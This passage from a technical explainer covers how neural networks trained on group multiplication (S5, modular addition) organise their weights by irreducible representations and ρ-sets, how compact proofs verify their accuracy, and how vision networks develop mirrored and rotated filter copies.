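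The only other subgroup with more than one element has 13 elements, and only one of the 13 quaternionic blocks contains functions that are constant on that subgroup's cosets. If trained dicyclic networks have substantial weight in the other twelve blocks, the coset account fails for the neurons with that weight. Brook reports that the quaternionic blocks are usually the last to form in training, but does not say which of them the networks use.

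### Why training concentrates each neuron on one irrep

Both accounts describe finished networks. He and colleagues prove that training produces the concentration, under assumptions that make the problem tractable:

- The nonlinearity is $\sigma(t) = t^2$.
- The network trains on the full multiplication table, with nothing held back for testing.
- Each neuron's lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ start in random directions and keep a fixed length.
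- The outputs are small enough for a simpler loss to approximate the usual one.

Squaring gives

$$(u(x)+v(y))^2 = u(x)^2 + v(y)^2 + 2u(x)v(y).$$

The simplified loss rewards a neuron for raising the correct answer's score above the average score. The first two terms make no difference. For a fixed $x$, the correct answer $xy$ runs through the whole group as $y$ varies, so $u(x)^2$ raises the correct answers by no more than the average, and the same holds for $v(y)^2$. This leaves

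$$2\sum_{x,y}\big(w(xy) - \bar w\big)\,u(x)\,v(y),$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean of $w$. If we split $u$, $v$ and $w$ into isotypic blocks, the sum becomes one term per irrep, and no term mixes different irreps.

Each term is a product of three factors, so dividing a neuron's weights between blocks makes the sum of the terms smaller. Suppose two blocks are equally good, and each of the three lists has half of its squared norm in each block. Every factor is then $1/\sqrt{2}$ of its full size, and each term is $(1/\sqrt{2})^3 \approx 0.35$ of its maximum. The two terms add up to about 0.71 of that maximum, while a neuron with all its weights in one block reaches 1.

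He and colleagues show that, with probability one over the random starting weights, training on the simplified loss leads each neuron to a single nontrivial irrep (with its conjugate if it is complex). Training also simplifies the weights within the block. For a real irrep they become

$$u(x) = p^\top \rho(x)\, q$$

for two vectors $p$ and $q$, with similar forms for $v$ and $w$. In the standard irrep, the weights for $x$ then depend on two vectors of four numbers each, instead of 16 independent numbers. An experiment on a group of order 21 matched both predictions.

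This result gives part of the coset account. If every $\rho(h)$ with $h$ in a subgroup leaves $p$ unchanged, then $u$ is constant on the subgroup's cosets. But the theorem doesn't require $p$ or $q$ to be such a vector, so it doesn't explain why the ReLU networks of Stander and colleagues have coset neurons. It also describes the eventual result of training on the simplified loss, but He and colleagues show that this loss stays close to the real one only for a limited time. The theorem doesn't cover grokking, where part of the table is missing from the training data.

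### Which irreps does a run select?

The theorem implies that each neuron settles on one irrep but doesn't determine which, and experiments on this have given conflicting results. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$ that differed only in their random seeds. Most used two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some used more. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did.

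Simplicity doesn't fully explain the pattern. Chughtai and colleagues expected the networks to use no irreps larger than the four-dimensional ones, since those are the smallest that distinguish all 120 permutations. The networks also used the standard irrep more often than the other four-dimensional one, even though the other one performs better for the same total size of weights.

In He and colleagues' setting, a neuron can gain more from a small irrep than from a large one. Yet when they trained a wide network on $S_4$, more neurons learned the larger irreps. They attribute this to the random starting weights, more of which lie in the larger blocks. By this reasoning, the six-dimensional irrep of $S_5$ should have an advantage because it starts with 30% of the weights, but none of the 50 networks used it. The experiments differ in their nonlinearity and training data, and He and colleagues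 counted neurons while Chughtai and colleagues counted the irreps used by the whole network. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, He and colleagues give a fuller answer. If such a group has no nontrivial real irreps and the two inputs share their weights, each neuron is equally likely to settle on any nontrivial irrep. In a simplified case with aligned phases, a neuron always settles on the irrep with the largest share at the start.

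The task doesn't determine which irreps a network's weights will contain, so a weight check that required a network for $S_5$ to use the sign and standard irreps would fail some networks that had learned the task perfectly.

### Why one irrep per neuron is not enough for equivariance

Even when every neuron uses a single irrep, the layer may not be equivariant. For example, a neuron for addition modulo 113 might have weights $\cos(\omega x + \alpha)$ and $\cos(\omega y + \beta)$. Shifting $x$ by one position changes $\alpha$ by $\omega$, which gives a different neuron with the same irrep. With ReLU, the group can act on the hidden layer only by reordering and rescaling neurons, so the layer is equivariant only if it also contains a neuron with the shifted phase.

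The two inputs can shift independently, and 113 is prime, so the shifts produce $113^2 = 12{,}769$ different neurons. An exactly equivariant layer would need all of them for every frequency it uses, but Stefanou's network had only 256 hidden neurons.

The output can break the symmetry as well, even in an ideal network. He and colleagues calculate the output of a network whose two inputs share their weights, as the number of neurons goes to infinity. For addition modulo 113, up to scale and a constant, the score of $z$ is 2 if $z = x+y$, plus 1 if $z = 2x$ and 1 if $z = 2y$. On the inputs 10 and 20, the correct answer 30 scores 2, while 20 and 40 score 1. Changing the inputs to 11 and 19 keeps the sum the same and should leave all the scores unchanged, but now 22 and 38 score 1 instead of 20 and 40. About a third of the variance in the scores breaks the symmetry, even though every neuron is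 in a single irrep and every answer is correct. This happens because shared weights make the phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal in every neuron, so the layer lacks the neurons that independent shifts would require.

Stefanou measured a similar failure in the network trained on addition modulo 113. Its scores depended almost entirely on $x+y$ and $z$, as they should, but only about 56% of their variance respected shifts of $x+y$ and $z$ by the same amount. Stefanou attributes part of this to the output weights, which treated the two directions in each block unequally. If they multiply the cosine of $s = \omega(x+y)$ by $\alpha$ and the sine by $\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now two output weights, the score is

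$$\alpha\cos s\cos\omega z + \beta\sin s\sin\omega z = \tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\cos(s-\omega z) + \tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\cos(s+\omega z).$$

The last term breaks the symmetry unless $\alpha = \beta$. This equality is the second requirement of Schur's lemma, which restricts the matrix inside each block. The isotypic shares can't show whether it holds, because both directions belong to the same block. The network still answered 99.77% of the test pairs correctly.

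The coset neurons of $S_5$ make equivariance much easier to achieve. Multiplying $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right turns the neuron for "sends 5 to 1" into the neuron for some other object and position, with the same five values. There are only 25 such neurons, so they fit into a hidden layer of 128. The number is small because the matrices of the standard irrep permute five vectors among themselves, one for each object. Such a set of vectors is called a ρ-set, and ρ-sets also reconcile the coset account with the irreps. An analyst has to compare the neurons with one another to find out whether a trained layer contains all 25, with matching weights.

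## Relations between neurons, and proofs of accuracy from symmetry

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for 100 networks trained on $S_5$. In about half of the networks, the relations between neurons are almost exactly those the symmetry requires. For most of that half, the researchers could then prove that nearly every answer is correct. This took about a third as long as trying every input.

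### Five vectors in four dimensions

A ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that an irrep's matrices permute, is easy to write down for the standard irrep of $S_5$. Take the five lists that have a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, and subtract the mean, $\tfrac15$, from every entry:

$$b_1 = \left(\tfrac45, -\tfrac15, -\tfrac15, -\tfrac15, -\tfrac15\right), \quad \dots, \quad b_5 = \left(-\tfrac15, -\tfrac15, -\tfrac15, -\tfrac15, \tfrac45\right).$$

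Each vector now sums to zero, so it lies in the four-dimensional space on which the standard irrep acts. A permutation that sends object 1 to position 3 turns $b_1$ into $b_3$. Each vector has squared length $\tfrac45$, and any two have dot product $-\tfrac15$, so the five are evenly spaced, about 104 degrees apart. They are the corners of the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues found a tetrahedron and an icosahedron in the weights of networks trained on two smaller groups, respectively $S_4$ and the group of 60 even permutations of five objects.

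Small ρ-sets are unusual. The permutations in $S_5$ turn a randomly chosen vector into 120 different vectors, so any ρ-set that contains it has at least 120 members.

### How the neurons are related

In the notation of the previous section, a neuron has weights $u(x)$ and $v(y)$ for the two inputs and $w(z)$ for the answers. For irreps with more than one dimension, Wu and colleagues found that these weights have the form, up to scale,

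$$u(x) = b^\top\rho(x)\,a, \qquad v(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)\,b', \qquad w(z) = -b^\top\rho(z)\,b'.$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are members of a ρ-set, and $a$ is a vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. The circuit contains every pair $(b, b')$, so there are 25 pairs for the standard irrep. Several neurons often have the same pair, but the combined strength of the neurons with a given pair is the same for every pair.

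The example neuron from the previous section has $a = (4,2,0,-2,-4)$, $b = b_1$ and $b' = b_5$. The formula also determines the neuron's output weights, which are $-0.8$ for answers that send 5 to 1 and $0.2$ for all others. The coset account required only that the first value be lower than the second.

All of this can be read from the weights without running the network. Wu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

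1. They fitted each list of weights with the entries of $\rho$, which gave three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ per neuron, so that $u(x) \approx \operatorname{tr}(\rho(x)A)$, and similarly for $v$ and $w$.
2. They found that $C$ is close to a positive multiple of $BA$, so the input weights determine the output weights up to scale.
3. They found that each matrix has rank one, which means that two vectors describe it.
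4. They compared these vectors within and between neurons, and found that one of them, $a$, is the same everywhere.
5. They grouped the remaining vectors into clusters and checked that $\rho$ permutes the cluster centres.

For irreps that can't be written with real matrices, the fitted matrices have rank two or four instead of one. The group of order 21 on which He and colleagues tested their theorem has such irreps, including two of dimension three that are complex conjugates of each other.

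Wu and colleagues prove that a single list of input weights has this form exactly when it lies in one irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup with more than one element, so for a single list the form adds nothing to the earlier observations. Their account adds the relations between a neuron's three lists and between different neurons.

It also helps explain why networks prefer some irreps. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair in the ρ-set, so the size of the smallest ρ-set determines its cost:

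| Irrep of $S_5$ | Smallest ρ-set | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (four-dimensional) | 5 | 25 |
| One of the five-dimensional irreps | 6 | 36 |
| The other four-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues point out that the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues used irreps with smaller ρ-sets more often. (Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the other five-dimensional irrep, but its ρ-set has ten, one for each way to choose two of the five objects.) In particular, the size of the ρ-sets explains why those networks preferred the standard irrep to the other four-dimensional one. A hidden layer of 128 neurons is too small for a complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep, which none of those networks used.

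### Adding up the neurons

The circuit's score for answer $z$ is the sum over all pairs,

$$f(x,y)_z = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big].$$

To see that it is bi-equivariant, define $c = \rho(x^{-1})\,b$ and $c' = \rho(y)\,b'$. Since $\rho$ permutes the ρ-set, $c$ runs through the whole set as $b$ does, and the same holds for $c'$ and $b'$. Now substitute $b = \rho(x)\,c$ and $b' = \rho(y^{-1})\,c'$. The matrices are orthogonal, so $\rho(x)^\top\rho(x)$ is the identity, and the terms become

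$$b^\top\rho(x)\,a = c^\top a, \qquad a^\top\rho(y)\,b' = a^\top c', \qquad b^\top\rho(z)\,b' = c^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'.$$

The score is therefore

$$f(x,y)_z = -\sum_{c,\,c'} c^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'\;\text{ReLU}\big[a^\top(c-c')\big],$$

which depends on the inputs and the answer only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$.

The substitution only reorders the terms, so every pair must be present with equal strength and all neurons must have the same $a$. If $a$ differed between neurons, its value inside the ReLU would depend on which neuron a term came from, and therefore on $x$ and $y$.

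Multiplying $x$ on the left by $g$ turns the weights of the neuron for $(b, b')$ into those of the neuron for $(\rho(g^{-1})\,b,\, b')$. The hidden action therefore permutes the 25 neurons. ReLU commutes with this permutation, and both layers pass the weight check.

With the five values above, the scores are simple enough to calculate by hand. Write $q$ for $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. Then

$$f(x,y)_z = 8 - \sum_{j=1}^{5}\text{ReLU}\big[a_{q(j)} - a_j\big].$$

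For the correct answer, $q$ is the identity and the score is 8. Any other $q$ replaces at least one of the five values with a larger one, which lowers the score. The next-highest score is 6, which occurs when $q$ swaps two neighbouring values.

A swap of the values 4 and $-4$ scores 0, although it has the same cycle lengths as a swap of neighbours. The circuit therefore breaks the task's remaining symmetry, in which $x$ becomes $xk^{-1}$ and $y$ becomes $ky$. If the circuit also respected that symmetry, the scores would be a multiple of the standard character plus a constant, but the character explains only 53% of their variance. This may partly explain why characters left some of the variance unexplained in the network of Chughtai and colleagues. The result of a weight check can therefore depend on how much of the task's symmetry the analyst includes.

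### The sign circuit

The sign irrep takes only the values 1 and $-1$, so it doesn't need a double sum. Two neurons with opposite input weights compute $|\operatorname{sgn}(x) - \operatorname{sgn}(y)|$, which is 0 if the signs agree and 2 if they differ. It follows that

$$\operatorname{sgn}(z)\,\big(1 - |\operatorname{sgn}(x)-\operatorname{sgn}(y)|\big) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\operatorname{sgn}(y)\operatorname{sgn}(z) = \operatorname{sgn}(x^{-1}zy^{-1}).$$

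The 1 in the brackets comes from the output offsets, constants that the network adds to the scores.

The sign circuit is exactly bi-equivariant on all 14,400 inputs, yet its first layer fails the weight check. Multiplying $x$ by an odd permutation turns $\operatorname{sgn}(x) - \operatorname{sgn}(y)$ into $-\operatorname{sgn}(x) - \operatorname{sgn}(y)$, which neither neuron computes. The residual is at least 50% no matter how the hidden action reorders the two neurons. This doesn't contradict the theorems on layerwise equivariance, because they assume symmetry on every vector a layer could receive, while the circuit has it only on one-hot inputs, where the signs are exactly 1 or $-1$.

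Trained networks can also have neurons that compute the ReLU of $\operatorname{sgn}(x)+\operatorname{sgn}(y)$ and of its negative. If these are as strong as the other two, the circuit needs no offset and passes the check. But Wu and colleagues found that the offsets are large in practice, which suggests that the two kinds of neuron usually differ in strength. Networks that have learned the task perfectly could therefore fail the check.

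### All or nothing

Exact bi-equivariance has a surprising consequence for accuracy. Suppose the scores depend only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, and the highest score occurs when this equals some permutation $c$. Solving $x^{-1}zy^{-1} = c$ for $z$ shows that the network's answer is always

$$z = xcy.$$

If $c$ is the identity, the network's answer is $xy$, which is correct on every input. If $c$ is anything else, $xcy$ differs from $xy$ for every $x$ and $y$, so the network is wrong on every input.

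Ties are the only exception, and they also occur on every input or none. With the sign circuit alone, for example, the correct answer always ties with 59 others. The correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer is also the same on every input, because every input gives the same 120 scores in a different order.

One input is therefore enough to determine the accuracy of an exactly bi-equivariant network. It is easiest to set both $x$ and $y$ to the identity and check whether the identity gets the highest score. For the standard irrep, Wu and colleagues prove that no answer scores higher than the correct one for any vector $a$, though another answer can tie with it if $a$ has two equal entries.

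Passing a weight check doesn't imply that a network is accurate, because flipping the sign of every output weight leaves all the residuals unchanged but gives the correct answer the lowest score on every input.

### Explanations as short proofs

Trained networks are never exactly symmetric, so one forward pass can't establish their accuracy. To get a guarantee, Wu and colleagues use compact proofs, an approach that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced. A program called the verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can make the bound uselessly low but can't make it too high.

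The record of the program's run is a proof of the bound, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof, while simply returning zero takes no work and gives only a trivial bound. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than trying every input, with a bound close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that compact proofs measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, and that they work for explanations found by any method.

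Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives a mean accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that treats the network's computational paths separately takes about $2^{25}$ operations and guarantees 95.3%. Part of this reduction comes from symmetry, since the largest of four numbers doesn't depend on their order. The networks' outputs barely depended on the order either, so the proof could assume the worst order in each case without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much. More detailed explanations reduced the work to about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best guarantee was then only 70.2%.

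Small errors were the main obstacle. One product of four weight matrices was very close to rank one. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The bound for deep networks in the section on computing the check becomes loose for the same reason.

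Another obstacle is that researchers have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes deriving the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe a model's internal activity using a small number of active features.

### The verifier for $S_5$

For networks trained on $S_5$, the explanation labels each neuron with its irrep, its ρ-set and its vectors $a$, $b$ and $b'$. The verifier of Wu and colleagues then does the following:

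1. It checks that the labels describe an exactly symmetric circuit, with genuine ρ-sets, a constant $a$ and equal strengths.
2. It builds an idealised network from the labels.
3. It runs the idealised network on one input and records the margin $M$, the lead of the correct answer over its closest competitor. By bi-equivariance, the margin is the same on every input.
4. For each pair $x, y$, it computes an upper bound $L(x,y)$ on how much of this lead the real network could lose.
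5. It returns the share of pairs for which $M > L(x,y)$.

On those pairs, the real network must give the correct answer, because it differs too little from the idealised network to change which answer ranks first.

Most of the work is in step 4. Let $h$ be the list of hidden activations on an input, $w(z)$ the list of output weights for answer $z$, and $\beta(z)$ the offset, with tildes for the idealised network. Subtracting and adding a term, as in the earlier bound for a two-layer network, shows that no score differs between the two networks by more than

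$$\max_z\|w(z)-\tilde w(z)\|\,\|h\| \;+\; \max_z\|\tilde w(z)\|\,\|h-\tilde h\| \;+\; \max_z|\beta(z)-\tilde\beta(z)|.$$

To get $L(x,y)$, the verifier adds the amount by which the correct answer scores lower in the real network than in the idealised one.

The verifier thus still computes the hidden activations for each of the 14,400 pairs, but it saves time by computing only one of the 120 scores for each pair. Wu and colleagues also derive a looser bound that uses the sizes of the weights instead of the activations, so the verifier doesn't have to go through the pairs one by one.

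### What the verifier proved

Wu and colleagues trained their 100 networks, each with 128 hidden neurons, on 40% of the multiplication table. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The mean bound was 50.4%, but most bounds were close to either 100% or 0%. The networks' true accuracy averaged 100%.

Wu and colleagues found no departure from the ρ-set account in 55 networks, and the mean bound for those networks was 91.7%. These networks account for nearly all of the overall mean, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%. The verifier proved almost no accuracy for the other 45 networks.

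The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the time needed to find the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The search was somewhat fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. The bound is valid for any explanation, so this selection doesn't undermine the results. The guarantee has little practical value for a group this small, because trying every input is fast. The result matters more as evidence that the explanation captures nearly everything in the weights that affects the answers.

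In further support of this, replacing the trained weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss in every network with no detected departure. Projection did worse in the CT networks of Berndt and Stühmer, perhaps because the projection used a hidden action assumed in advance, whereas Wu and colleagues derived theirs from the weights.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset account, but it gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. The verifier's idealised networks did score the correct answer highest, but their lead was much smaller than the possible difference from the real networks. This is weak evidence against the coset account, because the verifier has to use the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They argue that a useless bound is generally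 only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for it.

The guarantees also cover only accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of bounding the loss, which depends on how confident the network is in its answers as well as whether they are right, but neither gave a meaningful bound.

### A vector that varies between neurons

Many of the networks with useless bounds broke the symmetry in one of two ways. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons. The change of variables then fails, and the correct answer's lead can differ between inputs.

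These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than those with a constant $a$. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had stopped at a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights can't improve. They suggest that training usually makes $a$ constant because this gives the correct answer the same lead on every input. Morwani and co-authors had shown that the solution with the largest possible margin has this property in networks that square instead of applying ReLU. Even where $a$ varied, the different vectors lay in a single plane, which suggests further structure that nobody has explained yet.

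### Missing pairs

In other networks, some pairs $(b, b')$ had no neuron, which can make a wrong answer score as high as the correct one. In the 25-neuron example, the neuron for $b_1$ and $b_5$ lowers the scores of answers that send 5 to 1. When both inputs are the identity, the correct answer, also the identity, scores 8, and the answer that swaps objects 1 and 5 scores 0. Without that neuron, both score 6.4.

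The same kind of tie occurs on the 40% of inputs where the missing neuron would have been active, and nothing changes on the other 60%. Because the symmetry is broken, the circuit's accuracy is no longer all or nothing and depends on how the ties are resolved. Adding a sign circuit resolves some ties, but 24% of inputs still have one.

The trained networks with missing pairs still answer almost everything correctly, so something must make up for the missing neurons. Wu and colleagues speculate that the incomplete sum approximates an integral, as it does in some networks trained on modular addition.

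### Sums that approximate an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. The transformers had 512 hidden neurons, and their attention was fixed so that they treated both inputs alike. Each neuron mostly uses one frequency. If $\omega$ is the corresponding angle, the neuron's weights are approximately

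$$u(x) = \cos(\omega x + \varphi), \qquad v(y) = \cos(\omega y + \varphi), \qquad w(z) = \cos(\omega z + 2\varphi),$$

where the phase $\varphi$ varies between neurons. As in the ρ-set circuit, the input weights determine the output weights, and this similarity is what led Wu and colleagues to try the relation between $A$, $B$ and $C$.

The input to the ReLU is

$$\cos(\omega x+\varphi) + \cos(\omega y+\varphi) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(x+y)}{2}+\varphi\big).$$

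The factor with $x-y$ is the same for every neuron, so set it aside for now. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, and the sum over neurons is therefore close to an integral over all phases:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(x+y)}{2}+\varphi\big)\Big]\cos(\omega z+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos\big(\omega(x+y-z)\big).$$

We can evaluate the integral by substituting $\theta = \varphi + \omega(x+y)/2$, which removes the inputs from the ReLU, just as the substitution of $c$ and $c'$ did in the ρ-set circuit. The symmetry in that circuit moved each neuron exactly onto another, but here a shift can move a neuron to a phase that no other neuron has, so the layer isn't exactly equivariant. The output is still nearly symmetric because a sum over evenly spaced points on a circle hardly depends on where the points start.

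In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. They also derived an error bound without checking every input. The function under the integral uses the absolute value in place of the ReLU, because the ReLU's linear half integrates to zero. This function has a slope of at most 2, so the error from each neuron can be bounded using only its phase and strength. The bounds were between 48% and 70%, more than ten times the actual errors but below the 100% that would make them meaningless.

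The pattern was common but not universal. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Those 100 networks had 358 combinations of network and frequency, and 82% of these had errors below 10%.

The remaining factor $|\cos(\omega(x-y)/2)|$ breaks the symmetry. Moving one input forward and the other back by the same amount leaves the correct answer unchanged but changes this factor, and when the factor is close to zero, the scores hardly distinguish the answers. Most neurons also have a weaker component at twice their main frequency, which largely compensates by favouring the correct answer when the factor is small. As a result, the symmetric formula $\cos(\omega(x+y-z))$ explained 98% of the variance in the scores, compared with 86% for the formula that includes the factor.

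Something similar could happen in networks on $S_5$ and other groups. If a ρ-set is large, an evenly spread selection of its pairs might give nearly the same sum as the full set, and other neurons might correct the remaining difference. Wu and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, and their results on other groups are hard to interpret. They found departures from the ρ-set account in 48% of networks trained on $S_4$ and 78% of networks trained on the even permutations of five objects. Missing pairs were much more common in both groups than in $S_5$.

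A lack of neurons probably isn't the whole explanation. An icosahedron has 12 corners and so 144 pairs, and those networks had 256 neurons. A tetrahedron has 16 pairs, and the networks on $S_4$ had 64 neurons. But 16 pairs are very few for approximating an integral, so the conjecture is more plausible for large ρ-sets than for small ones. The conjecture could be tested on the weights alone, since it predicts that the pairs in an incomplete circuit are evenly spread over the ρ-set.

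## Vision networks: mirrored and rotated copies of filters

Classifying photographs is only a roughly symmetric task, because mirroring a photograph of a dog still leaves a dog, but mirroring writing changes it. Nothing in an ordinary image classifier forces its weights to respect mirroring or rotation, but researchers have found mirrored and rotated copies of the same weights in many such networks. The copies match much more closely in some networks than in others.

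Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer receives a stack of maps called input channels. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue parts of the image. The layer slides filters, made of small grids of weights, across the maps. Each filter produces one output channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. The filters are the same everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the output maps, apart from effects at the edges. The network has to learn any other symmetry.

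### Rotated families in InceptionV1

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Many of its neurons (here, channels) are transformed versions of one another. One family has ten curve detectors, each responding to curves in a different orientation. Rotating the image around a point shifts the activity from one detector to the next, so a rotation acts on the hidden layer roughly by reordering these ten neurons, which ReLU permits.

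In other families, the filters differ in size or hue. In the middle layers, rotated families become less common and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common. This is probably because curves occur in photographs at every angle, whereas dogs are usually upright and face either way.

The weights have the same structure. High-low frequency detectors respond to a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one. They all take input from the same features in the previous layer, and their weights are rotated copies of one pattern. When both layers contain a family of features, the weight between two features depends on how they are related. An early curve detector excites a later one of the same orientation and inhibits one of the opposite orientation. Between colour detectors, the weight is positive for the same hue, negative for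 slightly different hues and close to zero for very different ones.

Olah and colleagues compare this with the rule that designers build into equivariant networks. If $T$ transforms features, the weight from feature $a$ to feature $b$ satisfies

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}.$$

For a symmetry $T$ that reorders neurons, this rule is the intertwiner equation $P_{\text{out}}W = WP_{\text{in}}$, where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the permutation matrices of $T$ on the two layers. In a convolutional layer, each weight is a small grid, which also has to rotate.

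InceptionV1 follows the rule only approximately. Ten evenly spaced curve detectors are 36 degrees apart, and a square grid of pixels has no exact rotation by 36 degrees. Some families are missing a copy, so a reordering has no filter to map the missing copy's neighbour to. Other families vary in ways that don't correspond to a simple change of the image. For example, some dog-head detectors come in versions for short and long snouts, but no matrix acting on pixels lengthens a dog's snout, so an analyst couldn't write down $\rho_{\text{in}}$.

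Olah and colleagues found these families by inspecting neurons and didn't measure how far the weights depart from the rule. For some of the illustrations, they chose neurons with especially clean weights. They also trained another network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies built in. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it developed counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including the curve detectors. This makes it less likely that the researchers only imagined the families, though it doesn't show how exact the copies in InceptionV1 are.

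Olah and colleagues saw some equivariance in every model they studied that was trained on natural images. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) reports that many channels in the middle of ResNet18, which has skip connections, respond similarly to an object at different sizes.

### The constraint for mirror symmetry

Mirroring is easier to test than rotation, because it acts exactly on a pixel grid and its group has only two elements. Let $\psi$ be all the weights of a convolutional layer, and let $\tau$ mirror each small grid from left to right. Suppose that mirroring the image mirrors every map in the network and also reorders the channels, by a permutation $P_0$ on the layer's input and $P_1$ on its output. The layer is then equivariant exactly when

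$$\tau(\psi) = P_1\,\psi\,P_0^\top.$$

This equation, the kernel constraint, requires that mirroring all the filters has the same effect as reordering the channels. Mirroring a filter twice restores the original, so each permutation can only swap pairs of channels or leave channels in place.

For example, take one input channel and three filters that are one pixel high:

$$(1, 0, -1), \qquad (-1, 0, 1), \qquad (1, 2, 1).$$

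Mirroring exchanges $(1,0,-1)$ with $(-1,0,1)$ and leaves $(1,2,1)$ unchanged, so the layer satisfies the constraint. Suppose a filter in the next layer takes these three channels as input, and mirroring should not exchange its output channel with another. The filter can apply any grid of weights to the channel from $(1,0,-1)$, but it must apply the mirror image of that grid to the channel from $(-1,0,1)$ and a symmetric grid to the channel from $(1,2,1)$.

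The constraint makes all filters symmetric if every channel stays in place, and halves the number of free weights if every channel has a partner. Bökman and Kahl built a version of VGG11, a standard convolutional network, in which every channel has a partner, reducing the number of weights from 9.23 million to 4.61 million.

### Finding each channel's partner

In an ordinary trained network, the permutations are unknown. To find them, Bökman and Kahl copy the network, mirror every filter in the copy, and align the copy's channels with the original's by activation matching. They run both networks on training images, measure how similar each channel of one is to each channel of the other, and pick the reordering with the best overall similarity in each layer.

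They expect a good alignment because of a 2022 conjecture by Entezari and co-authors. If two networks are trained separately on the same data, the conjecture says, one can usually reorder the neurons of one network so that averaging its weights with the other's loses almost no accuracy. Suppose that mirrored images are as likely in the training data as the originals. If we mirror a network's initial filters and every image it sees in training, we get an equally likely training run, which ends in a mirrored copy of the same network. The conjecture should then also apply to the network and its mirrored copy.

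If the reordering also swaps channels in pairs, Bökman and Kahl conclude that the network nearly satisfies the kernel constraint. This step is informal, because the average of two sets of weights can perform well even when the two sets are not nearly equal.

### Merging a network with its mirror image

To measure the alignment, Bökman and Kahl average the original weights with those of the reordered mirrored copy:

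$$\tfrac12\left(\psi + P_1^\top\,\tau(\psi)\,P_0\right).$$

If the permutations exchange channels in pairs, this average is the equivariant projection of $\psi$. The experiment then measures how much accuracy a network loses when its weights are projected onto the intertwiners. Unlike Berndt and Stühmer's projection of CT networks, this projection uses a hidden action fitted to the network.

The merging barrier is the relative loss of accuracy,

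$$\frac{a - m}{a},$$

where $a$ is the mean accuracy of the two networks and $m$ is the accuracy of the merged one. Averaging two imperfect copies of a filter makes its responses vary less, so Bökman and Kahl first rescale each channel to restore the original variation.

They trained up to 24 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some networks had an invariance loss, an extra penalty for any difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. In the table, output asymmetry is the size of that difference relative to the size of the outputs.

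| Training of VGG11 | Accuracy | Output asymmetry | Merging barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 0.050 |
| Mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 0.040 |
| Mirrored images, invariance loss after the first fifth of training | 90.2% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Mirrored images, invariance loss throughout | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.0019 |
| Mirror symmetry built into every layer | 89.9% | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |

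A barrier of 0.040 means accuracy falls from 90.1% to about 86.5%. Merging two separately trained networks of this type gives a barrier of 0.051. Training on mirrored images alone therefore makes a network only slightly easier to merge with its own mirror image than with a different network.

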